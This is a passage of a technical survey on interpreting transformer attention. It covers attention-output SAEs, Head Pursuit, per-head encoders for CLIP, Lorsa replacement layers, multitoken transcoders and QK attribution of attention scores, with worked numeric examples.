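A token's value vector is a linear function of its residual stream if the layer normalisation is held fixed. A researcher can therefore use a second SAE to break the residual stream at an attended token into features and calculate how much each contributed. Some of those features come from earlier attention layers, where the researcher can repeat the procedure. Kissane and colleagues call this recursive direct feature attribution.

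They applied it to "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", which the model should continue with "he". The strongest attention feature in the eleventh layer received 0.52 from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave". Tracing back from "is" led to an early attention feature for tokens that follow "Dave". Some information about the name thus reached the end of the sentence through "is", which a single attention pattern would not have shown.

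However, the trace is far from complete. Of the 0.52 from "is", 0.13 came from the part of the residual stream that the second SAE failed to reconstruct, nearly twice as much as from any one feature. The researchers then followed a feature whose largest contribution came from an MLP, where the method has to stop because an MLP is not linear.

An attribution graph shows which features were active on one text and how much each contributed to others. Anthropic's original version replaced MLPs with transcoders but had no features for attention, so a link between two features summed every path through the attention heads between them. *Progress on Attention*, an informal update from April 2025 by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, added attention-output features to these graphs. Each attention step then had a definite layer and position, and examples of the text that activates it.

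Adding features from attention outputs to the graph helped less than Jermyn and colleagues expected. The new features often resembled ones already in the graph, or were easy to guess from them. For example, if a graph already links "Potter" in the text to a feature that predicts "Potter", a feature for "'Potter' comes next" adds little. Jermyn and colleagues do not report a measurement, and they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. Still, their experience suggests that an interpretable feature may add little to an explanation of the model's answer.

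### Why a head attended where it did

In the table above, the feature's activation is 4.0 because head A put 0.8 of its attention on "Potter". If the head had put 0.8 on the first "Harry" and 0.1 on "Potter", its total would have been 1.5 and the activation only 0.5. The activation therefore depends largely on the attention weights, which direct feature attribution treats as fixed. Neither the SAE nor the attribution explains why the head attended mostly to "Potter", since that depends on queries and keys, which the SAE doesn't take as input.

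Explaining why a head attends to a particular token matters most when choosing that token is the hard part of the task. In a multiple-choice question, the model has to attend to the right option, after which copying its letter is easy. An attention-output feature might indicate that the answer is "B", and attribution might trace this to the token "B", but neither would explain why the head attended to that token. Kissane and colleagues list this gap among the limits of their method, and Jermyn and colleagues consider it the main unsolved problem in understanding attention.

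An attention-output feature activates at the position that receives the information, so the texts that activate it don't directly show which properties of the attended tokens the head responds to. To find these, researchers have to compute the attribution separately for each text.

### A fixed dictionary of output tokens

After an SAE learns its dictionary, someone has to work out what each feature means. *Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) avoids this step by using directions with known meanings, taken from the unembedding matrix. This matrix has one direction per token and turns the final residual stream into a score for each token, so a head that writes along the direction for "December" makes "December" more likely.

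Their method describes one head at a time. It collects what the head writes on many texts, after averaging over the tokens of each text, and looks for the token direction that best matches the whole collection. If $u_k$ is the direction for token $k$ and $R_n$ is the part of the head's output on text $n$ that remains unexplained, the method chooses

$$k^* = \arg\max_k \sum_n \lvert u_k \cdot R_n \rvert$$

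The method then fits the outputs as closely as possible with all the directions chosen so far, subtracts the result and repeats. In the language model Mistral-7B, the first five tokens for one head were "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February". A simpler tool called the logit lens compares one activation with every token direction, which is like taking only the first step on a single text. On the same heads, the logit lens gave noisier, more repetitive lists.

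Basile and colleagues identified the heads most closely tied to a topic by restricting the dictionary to words on that topic and measuring how much of the variance in each head's output those words explained. They used this method to select heads for country names, then reversed the sign of those heads' outputs. Reversing 8 heads, 0.8% of the total, made Mistral-7B noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country and harmed its other answers less. Reversing randomly chosen heads from the same layers had little effect, while reversing heads chosen with the logit lens harmed both kinds of answer equally.

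A second test used words from toxic replies. With the new method, reversing 32 heads cut toxic replies to 66% of the original number on one set of prompts and 49% on another, compared with 71% and 68% for the logit lens. With only 8 heads reversed, however, the logit lens did slightly better on the second set.

Like ablation, these tests show that the selected heads matter for the topic, but not whether those heads also do other things. The dictionary also limits what the method can find. Information such as "this name has occurred before" is useful to later layers but has no obvious token. An SAE can learn a direction for it, whereas Head Pursuit can only describe it in terms of words.

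### A separate encoder for each head

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) kept the learned dictionary but gave each head its own encoder. They studied CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its image encoder is a transformer whose tokens are image patches. Writing in an image easily misleads CLIP, which may classify a photograph of a cat as a goose if someone has put the word "Goose" on it. Liu and colleagues wanted to find the heads that read such writing.

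Their design is a transcoder that predicts what the attention layer adds to the residual stream. Each head's output $r^h$ goes through a separate encoder matrix $W_h$, and one decoder combines the results:

$$z = \text{TopK}\bigl([W_1 r^1, \ldots, W_H r^H] + b\bigr), \qquad \hat{o} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the 128 largest activations. Each feature depends on exactly one head, so researchers don't have to determine afterwards which head it belongs to.

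A shared encoder in the style of Kissane and colleagues, trained for comparison on the same data with the same number of features, learned features that were thoroughly mixed across heads. The head that contributed most to a feature typically supplied only 10% to 14% of it, compared with 6% to 8% under an even split, so assigning such a feature to one head means very little. In GELU-2L, one head supplied 94% of the "board" feature, but the models and training methods differ too much to explain the difference.

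Separate encoders also made it easier to identify the heads that process text in images. Features in these heads respond to images that have nothing in common except text, so Liu and colleagues scored each head by the similarity of the images that activate its features. They then compared the ranking with the effect of suppressing each head. In a small version of CLIP, the correlation was 0.71 with separate encoders and 0.49 with the shared one. In a larger version, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.12.

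The researchers then made the selected heads ignore the image patches. Average accuracy across five versions of CLIP rose from 46% to 82% on objects with misleading sticky notes and fell by one percentage point on ordinary images. This is good evidence that they found the right heads, but weaker evidence for the features, because a simple gradient measure that needs no dictionary ranked the heads almost as well.

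With a separate encoder for each head, no feature can detect a pattern across heads. Suppose two heads each output 1 when the text is a question, but each also outputs 1 in a different, unrelated situation. A shared encoder can add the two outputs and subtract 1.5, so that its feature is active only when both heads output 1. A separate encoder receives only its own head's output, which is 1 in either situation. The joint decoder can add up features from different heads, but it cannot remove the ambiguity from any one feature.

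In the comparison on CLIP, the shared encoder left 17% to 23% less of the variance unexplained than the separate encoders did. The simpler explanation is that it has more weights. Each separate encoder reads only its own head's output, so together they have one twelfth or one sixteenth as many encoder weights, depending on the model. The difference would also be expected if some computations extend over several heads. Liu and colleagues justify their design by assuming that different heads do different jobs, and because this assumption is built into their dictionary, the dictionary can't be used to test it.

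## Replacement layers made of many small heads

Unlike an attention-output SAE, a replacement layer must predict an attention layer's output from that layer's input alone, so it must also determine which tokens to attend to. The most developed example is Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which He and colleagues first described in April 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, Lorsa replaces the 12 heads of each attention layer with about 6,000 Lorsa heads, of which only 64 contribute at each token.

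### How Lorsa computes its output

A Lorsa head computes its attention weights in the same way as an original head, with queries and keys of the same size. The difference lies in what it moves. An original head in Pythia-160M takes 64 numbers from each attended token and can write in 64 directions, whereas a Lorsa head takes one number and writes in one direction. At token position $i$, the layer goes through five steps:

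1. Each Lorsa head $m$ compares its query at $i$ with its keys at all positions up to $i$, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights $A^m_{ij}$.
2. It reads one number from each of those tokens, $v^m_j = w^m_v \cdot x_j$.
3. It averages these numbers, weighted by attention, to get its activation, $z^m_i = \sum_{j \le i} A^m_{ij}\, v^m_j$.
4. The layer keeps the $K$ Lorsa heads with the largest activations at this position and ignores the rest.
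5. Each of these $K$ Lorsa heads writes along its own fixed direction $w^m_o$, in proportion to its activation, and the layer adds up the results:

$$\hat{o}_i = \sum_{m \,\in\, \text{top } K} z^m_i\, w^m_o$$

In a layer with four Lorsa heads and $K = 2$, only the two heads with the largest activations contribute to the output at each token. At the second "Harry" in "Harry Potter … Harry", one head might put 0.9 of its attention on "Potter". If it reads 5 there and 0 from every other token, its activation is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the other three heads have activations of 2, 0.7 and 0.1, the layer writes 4.5 times one direction plus 2 times another.

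Training minimises the squared distance between $\hat{o}_i$ and the original layer's output at the same position. As in a Top-k SAE, the limit of $K$ replaces a sparsity penalty. He and colleagues trained on 800 million tokens for each model. Lorsa generally has a higher error than an SAE on the same layer, as expected, since an SAE receives the vector it has to reconstruct.

A Lorsa head's activation is a sum over attended tokens, so researchers can see how much each token contributed, as they can with direct feature attribution for an SAE. But an SAE feature may draw on the attention patterns of every head in the layer, while a Lorsa head has only one pattern. If the original layer spread a computation over three heads, a Lorsa head could combine it in one set of queries and keys for researchers to study.

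### Shared queries and keys

He and colleagues would have preferred to make the queries and keys one-dimensional as well, but Lorsa's predictions became much worse when these vectors had fewer than the 64 dimensions used in the original heads. This suggests that choosing where to attend takes many dimensions.

Full-size queries and keys are expensive. In Pythia-160M they need 2 × 768 × 64 = 98,304 weights, compared with 1,536 for a Lorsa head's value and output vectors. Giving each of 6,144 Lorsa heads its own set would take about 600 million weights to replace one layer of a model that has 160 million in total. Groups of Lorsa heads therefore share one QK circuit:

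| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the original layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads sharing each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Weights, compared with the original layer | 8 times as many | 8 times as many |

All the Lorsa heads in a group have the same attention pattern and differ only in what they read and write. As He and colleagues acknowledge, such a group is almost the same as an original head whose 64 output dimensions can switch on and off separately. They still treat the members as individual heads because the members often have related but distinct functions. In some groups, the members are not clearly related in meaning.

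To test whether Lorsa's QK circuits are just copies of the original ones, the researchers compared three versions. Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained when training started from random queries and keys, 11.2% when it started from the original heads' weights and could change them, and 12.4% when it had to keep those weights. They conclude that Lorsa learns something about attention that the original QK weights don't contain.

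The result also points to a weakness in the replacement layer, which can learn attention patterns that the original model doesn't have. The original patterns are known exactly, so any pattern that the original weights don't contain comes from the replacement layer, and training never required it to match anything in the model. However, the original QK weights perform nearly as well as the learned ones.

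### What Lorsa heads respond to

To compare the interpretability of Lorsa heads and SAE features, He and colleagues had GPT-4o write a one-sentence description of each component from eight texts on which it was most active. They scored each component by how well GPT-4o could then predict its activations from the description alone, on four texts with strong activations and four random ones.

They did this for 100 Lorsa heads and 100 SAE features in each of Pythia-160M's 12 layers, once for the activations and once for the tokens that contributed to them. Of the 24 comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and significantly lower in 3, and there was no significant difference in the other 15. In the conference version, He and colleagues again report that the two methods are equally interpretable.

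If the methods were equal in every layer, about one of the 24 comparisons would be significant by chance. Some of the nine differences are therefore probably real, but they don't all favour the same method. Both methods scored lower in later layers, perhaps because components there have more mixed functions, or because GPT-4o is bad at spotting connections between distant tokens. The scores measure how well a short description predicts a component's behaviour, so they can't show whether the original model contains anything like that component.

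Many Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M have narrow functions. One responds to Apple and its products, another to "public static" in Java code, and another to years of birth and death. He et al. also found Lorsa heads that perform versions of most of the roles earlier work had attributed to whole heads, including induction, succession, copy suppression and attention sinks.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found a less familiar kind of Lorsa head, which they call a thematic anchor. In these heads, all the later tokens in a sentence attend to earlier keywords on one topic, such as the presidency, alcohol addiction or terms of service. Based on these attention patterns, the researchers hypothesize that the heads keep the topic available so that the model continues to choose suitable vocabulary and grammar.

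### Three Lorsa heads for each number

To complete "36+62=", Llama-3.1-8B has to bring information about both numbers to the "=" sign. He and colleagues looked for Lorsa heads that matter for such sums and plotted the activation of each one over a grid of 100 × 100 possible pairs of numbers. For this sum, three Lorsa heads in one layer respond to the first number, and three in the layer before respond to the second. None of the six identifies a number by itself, but each one narrows down the possibilities:

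| Number | The Lorsa head responds if the number | Numbers still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | is between 27 and 43 | 27 to 43 |
| | ends in 4, 5 or 6 | 34, 35, 36 |
| | ends in 6, 7 or 8 | 36 |
| 62 | is between 55 and 99 | 55 to 99 |
| | is between 38 and 63 | 55 to 63 |
| | ends in 2 | 62 |

This agrees with earlier work on neurons, which found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of unrelated rules of thumb. SAE features in the same model follow very similar rules.

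These rules are less exact than they look in the table. The researchers also described the same Lorsa heads by the tokens they draw on in ordinary text, and those descriptions are looser. The head for 27 to 43 draws on numbers "near 30", and the head for final digits 6, 7 and 8 draws mostly on numbers ending in 7. The elimination shows that the six Lorsa heads together carry enough information to identify both numbers, which other parts of the model then add.

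The rules also change with the operation. In subtraction, the Lorsa head for numbers ending in 2 responds when the smaller of the two numbers ends in 2. In multiplication, it responds when the second number is 2 or 12, and in division only when it is 2. Another Lorsa head has no clear rule for addition or subtraction, but in multiplication and division it responds when the second number is 7, 11 or a multiple of either. One could describe each head as one function with several cases or as several functions.

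Lorsa may also need three components per number for a simpler reason. An original head might attend to "36" and copy everything the residual stream contains about it, including its rough size and last digit. If these properties lie along different directions, Lorsa needs a separate head for each, even though the original model moves them all in one step.

The numbering of the Lorsa heads hints that this happens. *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation from the method's developers, OpenMOSS, states that consecutive Lorsa heads share a QK circuit. The two heads that respond to the last digit of 36 are numbered 20,931 and 20,947. If the earlier models used the same order, both belong to one group of 128 heads with identical attention patterns, so they are two outputs of a single attention operation.

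### One behaviour in many pieces

Luger and colleagues object to one-dimensional outputs because they split simple rules across multiple heads. A Lorsa head's OV circuit is the rank-one matrix $w_o w_v^\top$, so, like an SAE feature, it always writes along the same direction. Lorsa therefore needs a collection of heads to represent a rule such as "write down the name you attend to", with each head covering a name or a group of names. Similarly, the SAE for GELU-2L needed a separate induction feature for each token.

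Some of the Lorsa heads for Pythia-160M look like the result of this kind of splitting. Three heads in the same layer have the label "abbreviations in parentheses", and one in an earlier layer has nearly the same label. These heads may do different things that the labels are too crude to distinguish, or they may each carry out part of one behaviour.

Luger and colleagues accept that one-dimensional outputs have an advantage. A polysemantic head can write its unrelated results in different directions, so components with one direction each can separate them. A single component can also represent a computation spread over several heads, because their outputs add up to one result in the residual stream. The disadvantage is that researchers then have to work out which components belong together. A shared QK circuit is only weak evidence that they do, because Lorsa heads share circuits to save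 weights, and some heads that share one have nothing else in common.

Luger and colleagues propose testing the existing methods on a few early-layer heads whose behaviour researchers already understand. In the line-width head, for example, a successful method should separate years, word pieces and line breaks without splitting each into dozens of fragments.

### Letting training choose the rank

In the same month as the first Lorsa paper, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic described a replacement layer that could avoid this splitting. Like Lorsa, it has many more heads than the original layer and learns to predict that layer's output. Unlike Lorsa, it doesn't fix the rank of the QK and OV circuits in advance. Instead, training adds a penalty for each replacement head that grows with the rank and strength of both circuits:

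$$\text{penalty} = \bigl(\lVert W_{QK} \rVert_* \, \lVert W_{OV} \rVert_*\bigr)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert W \rVert_*$ adds up how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. If every direction has strength 1, the nuclear norm equals the rank.

The exponent $\beta$ has to lie between a half and one. An example with $\beta = 0.75$ illustrates the lower bound. Suppose a layer has learned four unrelated patterns such as "keep … in mind", in which an earlier token and the current one together predict the next. Each pattern needs only a rank-one QK circuit and a rank-one OV circuit, so four separate replacement heads have a total penalty of 4 × 1 = 4. A single replacement head for all four would need rank 4 in both circuits and have a penalty of $(4 \times 4)^{0.75} = 8$, so the penalty favours keeping unrelated patterns in separate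 heads.

Now suppose the layer performs induction, with a QK circuit that matches tokens along four directions and an OV circuit that copies four directions. The penalty for one replacement head is again 8. Splitting the output among four heads would raise it to $4 \times (4 \times 1)^{0.75} \approx 11.3$, because each head needs the whole QK circuit to find the right token. The penalty now favours keeping the behaviour in one head. Lorsa always has to split it, and sharing QK circuits between heads makes this practical.

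Jermyn and colleagues found replacement heads for specific word patterns and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. They struggled to scale the replacement layer efficiently to large numbers of heads, and they had no clear measure for comparing the results of different loss functions and settings. They think the approach can probably work, though not easily, and they blame the training setup more than the idea. Since they never got a well-trained version, the experiment can't show whether real attention layers would split into the units that the penalty is designed to find.

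### Multitoken transcoders

After these difficulties, Jermyn and colleagues turned to simpler experiments that each address part of the problem. Their multitoken transcoder learns what information to move but takes the attention patterns from the original model. Each of its features has an encoder direction $w_m$, which detects something at the attended token, and a decoder direction $d_m$, which determines what the feature writes at the receiving token. Between the two, the feature combines the patterns of the original heads in fixed proportions $c_{m,h}$, called head loadings:

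$$f_{m,j} = \text{ReLU}(w_m \cdot x_j + b_m), \qquad \hat{o}_i = \sum_m d_m \sum_{j \le i} \Bigl(\sum_h c_{m,h}\, A^h_{ij}\Bigr) f_{m,j}$$

Suppose a surname feature has an activation of 4 at "Potter" and loadings of 0.5 on each of two heads, A and B. If head A attends from the second "Harry" to "Potter" with a weight of 0.8 and head B does so with a weight of 0.3, the feature's combined weight is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55. The feature writes 0.55 × 4 = 2.2 times its decoder direction at the second "Harry".

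This design shows both the tokens where a feature picks up information and the tokens where it delivers it. An SAE on attention outputs shows only the tokens where the information is delivered. However, a multitoken transcoder has to train on whole texts, while an SAE can train on one token position at a time.

The researchers trained transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the first break in a repeating pattern in code. Another tracks negative sentiment that is about to be negated, and its output changes sign at the negation. A common type of feature gives the current token positive weight and the previous token negative weight, which an ordinary attention pattern can't do because its weights are always positive. The researchers compare this to edge detection in images, but they don't know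 how it helps the model.

A second experiment tested whether what the model moves is tied to where it moves it. Jermyn and colleagues alternated between training an SAE to pick features without regard to attention and training a separate decoder to predict the layer's output by moving each feature with one head's pattern. They compared this with a transcoder that also gave each feature only one head but could learn features suited to the movement. The SAE-based features were much harder to interpret. Their predictions were somewhat better when very few features were active, but otherwise similar or substantially worse. This suggests that a good decomposition has to learn the features and their movement together, as Lorsa and the multitoken transcoder do. In a related comparison, transcoders that could combine several heads for one feature did better than those limited to one head.

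These results are preliminary. The transcoder uses the model's own attention patterns instead of computing them, so it can neither introduce a false explanation for a pattern nor show how the pattern arises.

### How many output directions a behaviour needs

Each multitoken transcoder feature has a single output direction, so a behaviour that needs 50 directions should appear as about 50 features with nearly the same head loadings. Jermyn and colleagues used this to look for natural sizes of attention behaviours. Fixed word patterns need only one output direction, while induction may need many because it can copy almost anything. If attention consisted of these two types of behaviour, the features should form many tiny clusters and a few very large ones.

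They grouped the features by head loadings with k-means clustering, which divides data into a chosen number of groups, and tried many numbers of groups. The cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, meaning that the number of clusters fell by a constant factor each time the size doubled. For example, there might be 1,000 clusters of 10 features, 250 of 20 and about 60 of 40, with no gap between small and large. An SAE trained on the value vectors of two layers gave a similar result.

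The researchers conclude that attention behaviours may range continuously from one output dimension to many. If so, Lorsa's choice of one dimension suits the simplest behaviours but becomes more wasteful as behaviours involve more dimensions, and no fixed number would suit them all. They suggest trying transcoders whose features differ in their number of output dimensions.

But a cluster groups features that the same original heads move, even if they have nothing else in common, so its size doesn't directly measure how many dimensions one behaviour needs. For instance, features for the three jobs of the line-width head could have identical loadings on that head. Some of the clusters that Jermyn and colleagues inspected had a clear theme, such as position in a sentence or punctuation. The large ones might still contain several unrelated behaviours, so the power law is weaker evidence about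 single behaviours than about heads.

### Inactive Lorsa heads

Lorsa finds fewer components than the figure of 6,000 heads suggests, because most heads in the first models were inactive. SAEs on attention outputs had the same problem, but He and colleagues note that well-configured SAEs of the same size on MLP outputs or the residual stream have few inactive features.

A likely reason emerged from a later study by the same group. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured how evenly different kinds of activations use the space available to them. If $p_k$ is the share of direction $k$ in the total spread of the activations, the effective rank is

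$$\exp\Bigl(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Bigr)$$

Four directions with shares of 0.25 each have an effective rank of 4. If the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the effective rank is about 2.6, or 64% of the maximum. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the maximum, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. This pattern held across several model families.

Training usually starts with components that point in random directions. For attention outputs, many of these directions lie mostly in parts of the space that the layer hardly uses, where a component may never become active. Wang and colleagues therefore initialised the components inside the part that the layer does use. Together with a change of optimiser, this reduced the share of inactive features from 87% to below 1% in SAEs with a million features. A version of the same initialisation sharply reduced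 the number of inactive Lorsa heads and improved Lorsa's predictions. The researchers report a strong correlation between low effective rank and inactive features, but say the causal mechanism is still an open question.

Wang and colleagues divided the Lorsa heads into one group for each original head in the layer, and initialized each group from that head's QK weights and the directions it reads and writes. OpenMOSS now strongly recommends initializing from the original weights. Lorsa therefore starts with the model's own division into heads, and changes it only as far as training requires. If a Lorsa head initialized this way matches an original head after training, the match is partly due to the initialization.

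### Errors that Lorsa and SAEs share

He et al. compared Lorsa and SAEs on the same attention layers and found that both had trouble with the same layers and tokens, and that their errors tended to point in similar directions. This may mean that both miss something systematic, such as very rare features or parts of the computation that a few linear directions can't capture.

When an SAE and Lorsa both break arithmetic into rules about ranges and last digits, that could mean the model uses those rules. But the agreement could also come from the format the two methods share, since both describe the layer's output as a sum of a few fixed directions. Agreement with a method that doesn't share this format would be more convincing.

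### Lorsa in circuit tracing

Replacement layers were originally meant to trace a computation through a whole model. Anthropic's attribution graphs, introduced in *Circuit Tracing*, include an error term for whatever the transcoders get wrong, so the output on each prompt exactly matches the original model's. But the graphs keep the original attention patterns fixed, so they don't explain how the model computed those patterns, as the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out.

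Lorsa can in principle close this gap because it computes its own attention patterns. He et al. tried this on a two-layer model, replacing the MLPs with transcoders and the attention layers with Lorsa, and recovered a clear circuit for induction. The model was too limited to show much else. They also looked for pairs of Lorsa heads in which one supplies the queries or keys of the other, as a previous-token head does for an induction head, but their early attempts failed.

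The OpenMOSS group has since applied the combination, under the name Complete Replacement Models, to Qwen3-1.7B, a much larger model. In April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that anyone can generate such graphs on Neuronpedia. Each Lorsa layer listed in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* has about 16,000 heads, with 64 active per token. For each Lorsa head in a graph, the site lists the features at the receiving and attended tokens that contributed most to the attention score.

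Such a list explains the attention of a whole group of Lorsa heads, because the group shares one QK circuit. In OpenMOSS's example settings for Qwen3-1.7B, 65,536 Lorsa heads share 16 QK circuits, so each group of 4,096 heads always attends to the same tokens for the same reasons. The documentation suggests using more QK circuits if the extra weights are acceptable. With so few QK circuits, the list can explain why the group attended to "Dallas", for example, but not why one head moved the state and another the name of a sports team. That depends on what each head reads from the token and on which heads are among the 256 that these settings keep active.

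## Splitting attention scores into query-key pairs

Neuronpedia lists the features behind a Lorsa head's attention, and researchers can make the same kind of list for one of the model's original heads without a replacement layer. They can do this because an attention score is bilinear. If the vectors of the receiving token and the attended token are both sums of parts, the score is the sum of the scores for every pair of parts, one from each token.

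### Multiplying out the score

Suppose an SAE on the residual stream breaks the receiving token's vector $x_i$ into features $f_m$ with activations $a_m$, and the attended token's vector $x_j$ into features $f_n$ with activations $a'_n$. Each vector also has a constant part $b$, which is the same for every token, and an error $e$, which the SAE failed to reconstruct. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the score is

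$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_m \sum_n a_m\, a'_n \,\bigl(f_m^\top W_{QK}\, f_n\bigr) + \text{terms containing } b \text{ or } e$$

The number in brackets is the interaction strength of two features in this head. It depends only on the head's weights and the dictionary, while the activations depend on the text.

For example, a head might compute the score for the right option in a multiple-choice question from the position just before the answer. If the query-side feature "multiple-choice answer comes next" has an activation of 2, the key-side feature "correct answer" has an activation of 3, and their interaction strength is 1, the pair contributes 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 to the score. With some invented numbers for the other parts, the whole table might look like this:

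| Receiving token | "correct answer" | "year" | Error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "multiple-choice answer comes next" | 6.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 6.7 |
| "open bracket" | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Constant part | 1.5 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.4 |
| Total | 7.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 8.3 |

The nine entries add up to exactly 8.3, the head's score for this pair of tokens. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) call this decomposition QK attribution in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. The sum is exact only because the table includes entries for the error, so a table with large error entries still adds up correctly but explains little.

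Real tables are much larger. The number of interactions can grow with the square of the number of features (*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, 2025), so 100 active features on each side make 10,000 pairs. Kamath and colleagues sort the pairs by size and examine the largest.

A simpler option is to list the features on each side separately, which shows each feature's total contribution but not the contribution of each pair. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this for heads in a model whose attention was made sparse by further training. But the totals can hide how features combine. When Claude Haiku 3.5 continues a text about "Aunt Mary Sue" from a second "Aunt Mary", the query-side feature for "Mary" interacts with a key-side feature for the token after "Mary". Separately, query-side and key-side features for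 the name of an aunt or uncle interact with each other. Kamath and colleagues saw no strong contributions from the other two combinations. If the two strong pairs contributed 4 each and the others nothing, each feature's total would be 4. The totals would be the same if all four pairs contributed 2, but the head would then be following a different rule.

### Finding the heads behind a link

A table explains one head's score for one pair of tokens, so researchers first have to find out which heads matter. Kamath and colleagues do this with head loadings, which divide a link between two features in an attribution graph among the heads that carry it. Take a source feature with activation $a_s$ and direction $v_s$ at position $j$, and a target feature with activation $a_t$ and direction $v_t$ at position $i$ in the next layer. The loading of head $h$ is

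$$a_s\, a_t\, \bigl(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, v_s\bigr)\, A^h_{ij}$$

With activations of 2 and 3, an OV strength of 0.5 and an attention weight of 0.8, the loading is 2 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 2.4. A head with the same OV strength but an attention weight of 0.1 has a loading of 0.3. These loadings vary with the text, unlike the fixed head loadings that a multitoken transcoder learns.

The formula needs features in adjacent layers. If two features are three layers apart and each layer has 12 heads, information can go through any of the 12 heads or bypass attention at each layer, which makes 13³ = 2,197 combinations. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using features of the residual stream at every layer, so that no link passes through more than one layer of heads. They also tried multitoken transcoders and attention-output SAEs, but the errors accumulated from layer to layer and dominated the graphs.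 With residual-stream features, however, links through MLPs are no longer linear, so an explanation that includes an MLP may hold only for the text in question.

### The multiple-choice circuit

When a user asks what year World War II ended and offers (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "B". Anthropic's earlier attribution graph linked the token "B" directly to this answer but didn't explain why the model chose that option. Kamath and colleagues used head loadings to identify a fairly small group of heads.

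In these heads, a "correct answer" feature on the right option interacts with two parts of the query: a feature that Luger and colleagues describe as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question", and the constant part, which is present in every text. The heads therefore always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the model has to choose an option. They then copy the option's letter, which earlier layers may have stored alongside its content.

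Kamath and colleagues tested this by steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation by hand. They weakened the "correct answer" feature on option B's tokens, and in two further tests they also added it to the tokens of option A or option C. They changed the feature on the key side, where it affects which tokens the heads attend to. The model's answer changed, and they consider the mechanism validated.

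The graph does not fully explain how the model recognises the correct answer in the first place. It suggests that the model combines information about 1945 with information from the question about the end of the war, but error terms obscure the links between tokens.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of preliminary reports, examined the same kind of head with 129 two-option questions. Claude Haiku 3.5 answered all of them correctly, and the expected pair of features again raised the score of the right option. The researchers compared this pair's interaction strength with that of 1,000 random pairs in the same head and found it far above their average.

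When a statement of harmful intent came before the question, the model's accuracy fell to 48.1%. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, but the heads no longer attended to that option reliably. The researchers traced this to a negative interaction between key-side features for harmful content and a query-side refusal feature. The interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average random pair, and a list of only the largest positive pairs would have missed it. Weakening the refusal feature on the query side of some heads restored most of the accuracy.

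*"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities*, an online post, objects to this whole account. It points out that a model can't mark an option as correct if the question comes after the options, because tokens can't draw on later ones. Yet on some sets of questions, Llama 3 models are right more than 90% of the time in either order. The heads that contribute most directly to the answer are also nearly the same in both cases, and the top few have the same ranking. The post concludes that these models mainly rely on some other mechanism.

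This shows that a "correct answer" feature can't be necessary for all multiple-choice questions, but it is weaker evidence about questions in the usual order, because one head can respond to different feature pairs in different texts. For example, the answer-selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 responds to many features that mark content as relevant. The author acknowledges that a list of heads can't distinguish between two mechanisms that use the same heads, but QK attributions for both orders in the same model could distinguish between them.

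### Heads that check whether two things match

QK attributions are most useful when neither token explains the attention without the other. Kamath and colleagues studied how Claude Haiku 3.5 answers yes or no to whether a banana is yellow. They found "concordance heads", which attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and "discordance heads", which attend when they don't. They found no clear evidence of the method one might expect, in which the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with "yellow".

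The pair of features for "yellow" and "banana" raises the score in the concordance heads and lowers it in the discordance heads. The pair for "red" and "banana" does the reverse. In the text about a yellow banana, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of both kinds of head. Attention shifted from the concordance heads to the discordance heads, and the answer changed from yes to no.

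The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", where a feature for numbers separated by intervals of five interacts with the "5" or the "6". The researchers call their conclusion preliminary because they don't yet know how many kinds of property these heads can check or exactly what the heads copy afterwards.

### Learning features from attention patterns

A dictionary for the residual stream has to describe everything the model represents at a token, including much that a given head ignores. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a project in Lee Sharkey's group at the research training programme MATS, learned features from the attention patterns instead. The project gives the softmax as one reason. If one token has a score of 5, lowering another token's score from −10 to −20 barely changes the attention weights, but an SAE trained to reconstruct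 queries and keys would still use some of its capacity to capture the difference between −10 and −20.

In the first of the method's two steps, one network predicts a layer's queries from the residual stream and another predicts its keys, each with its own dictionary of sparse features. The main loss compares the resulting attention patterns with the original ones. Two further losses combine predicted queries with original keys, and original queries with predicted keys. Without them, the networks could rotate all their queries and keys in the same way, which would leave every score unchanged but make the predicted vectors differ from the model's own.

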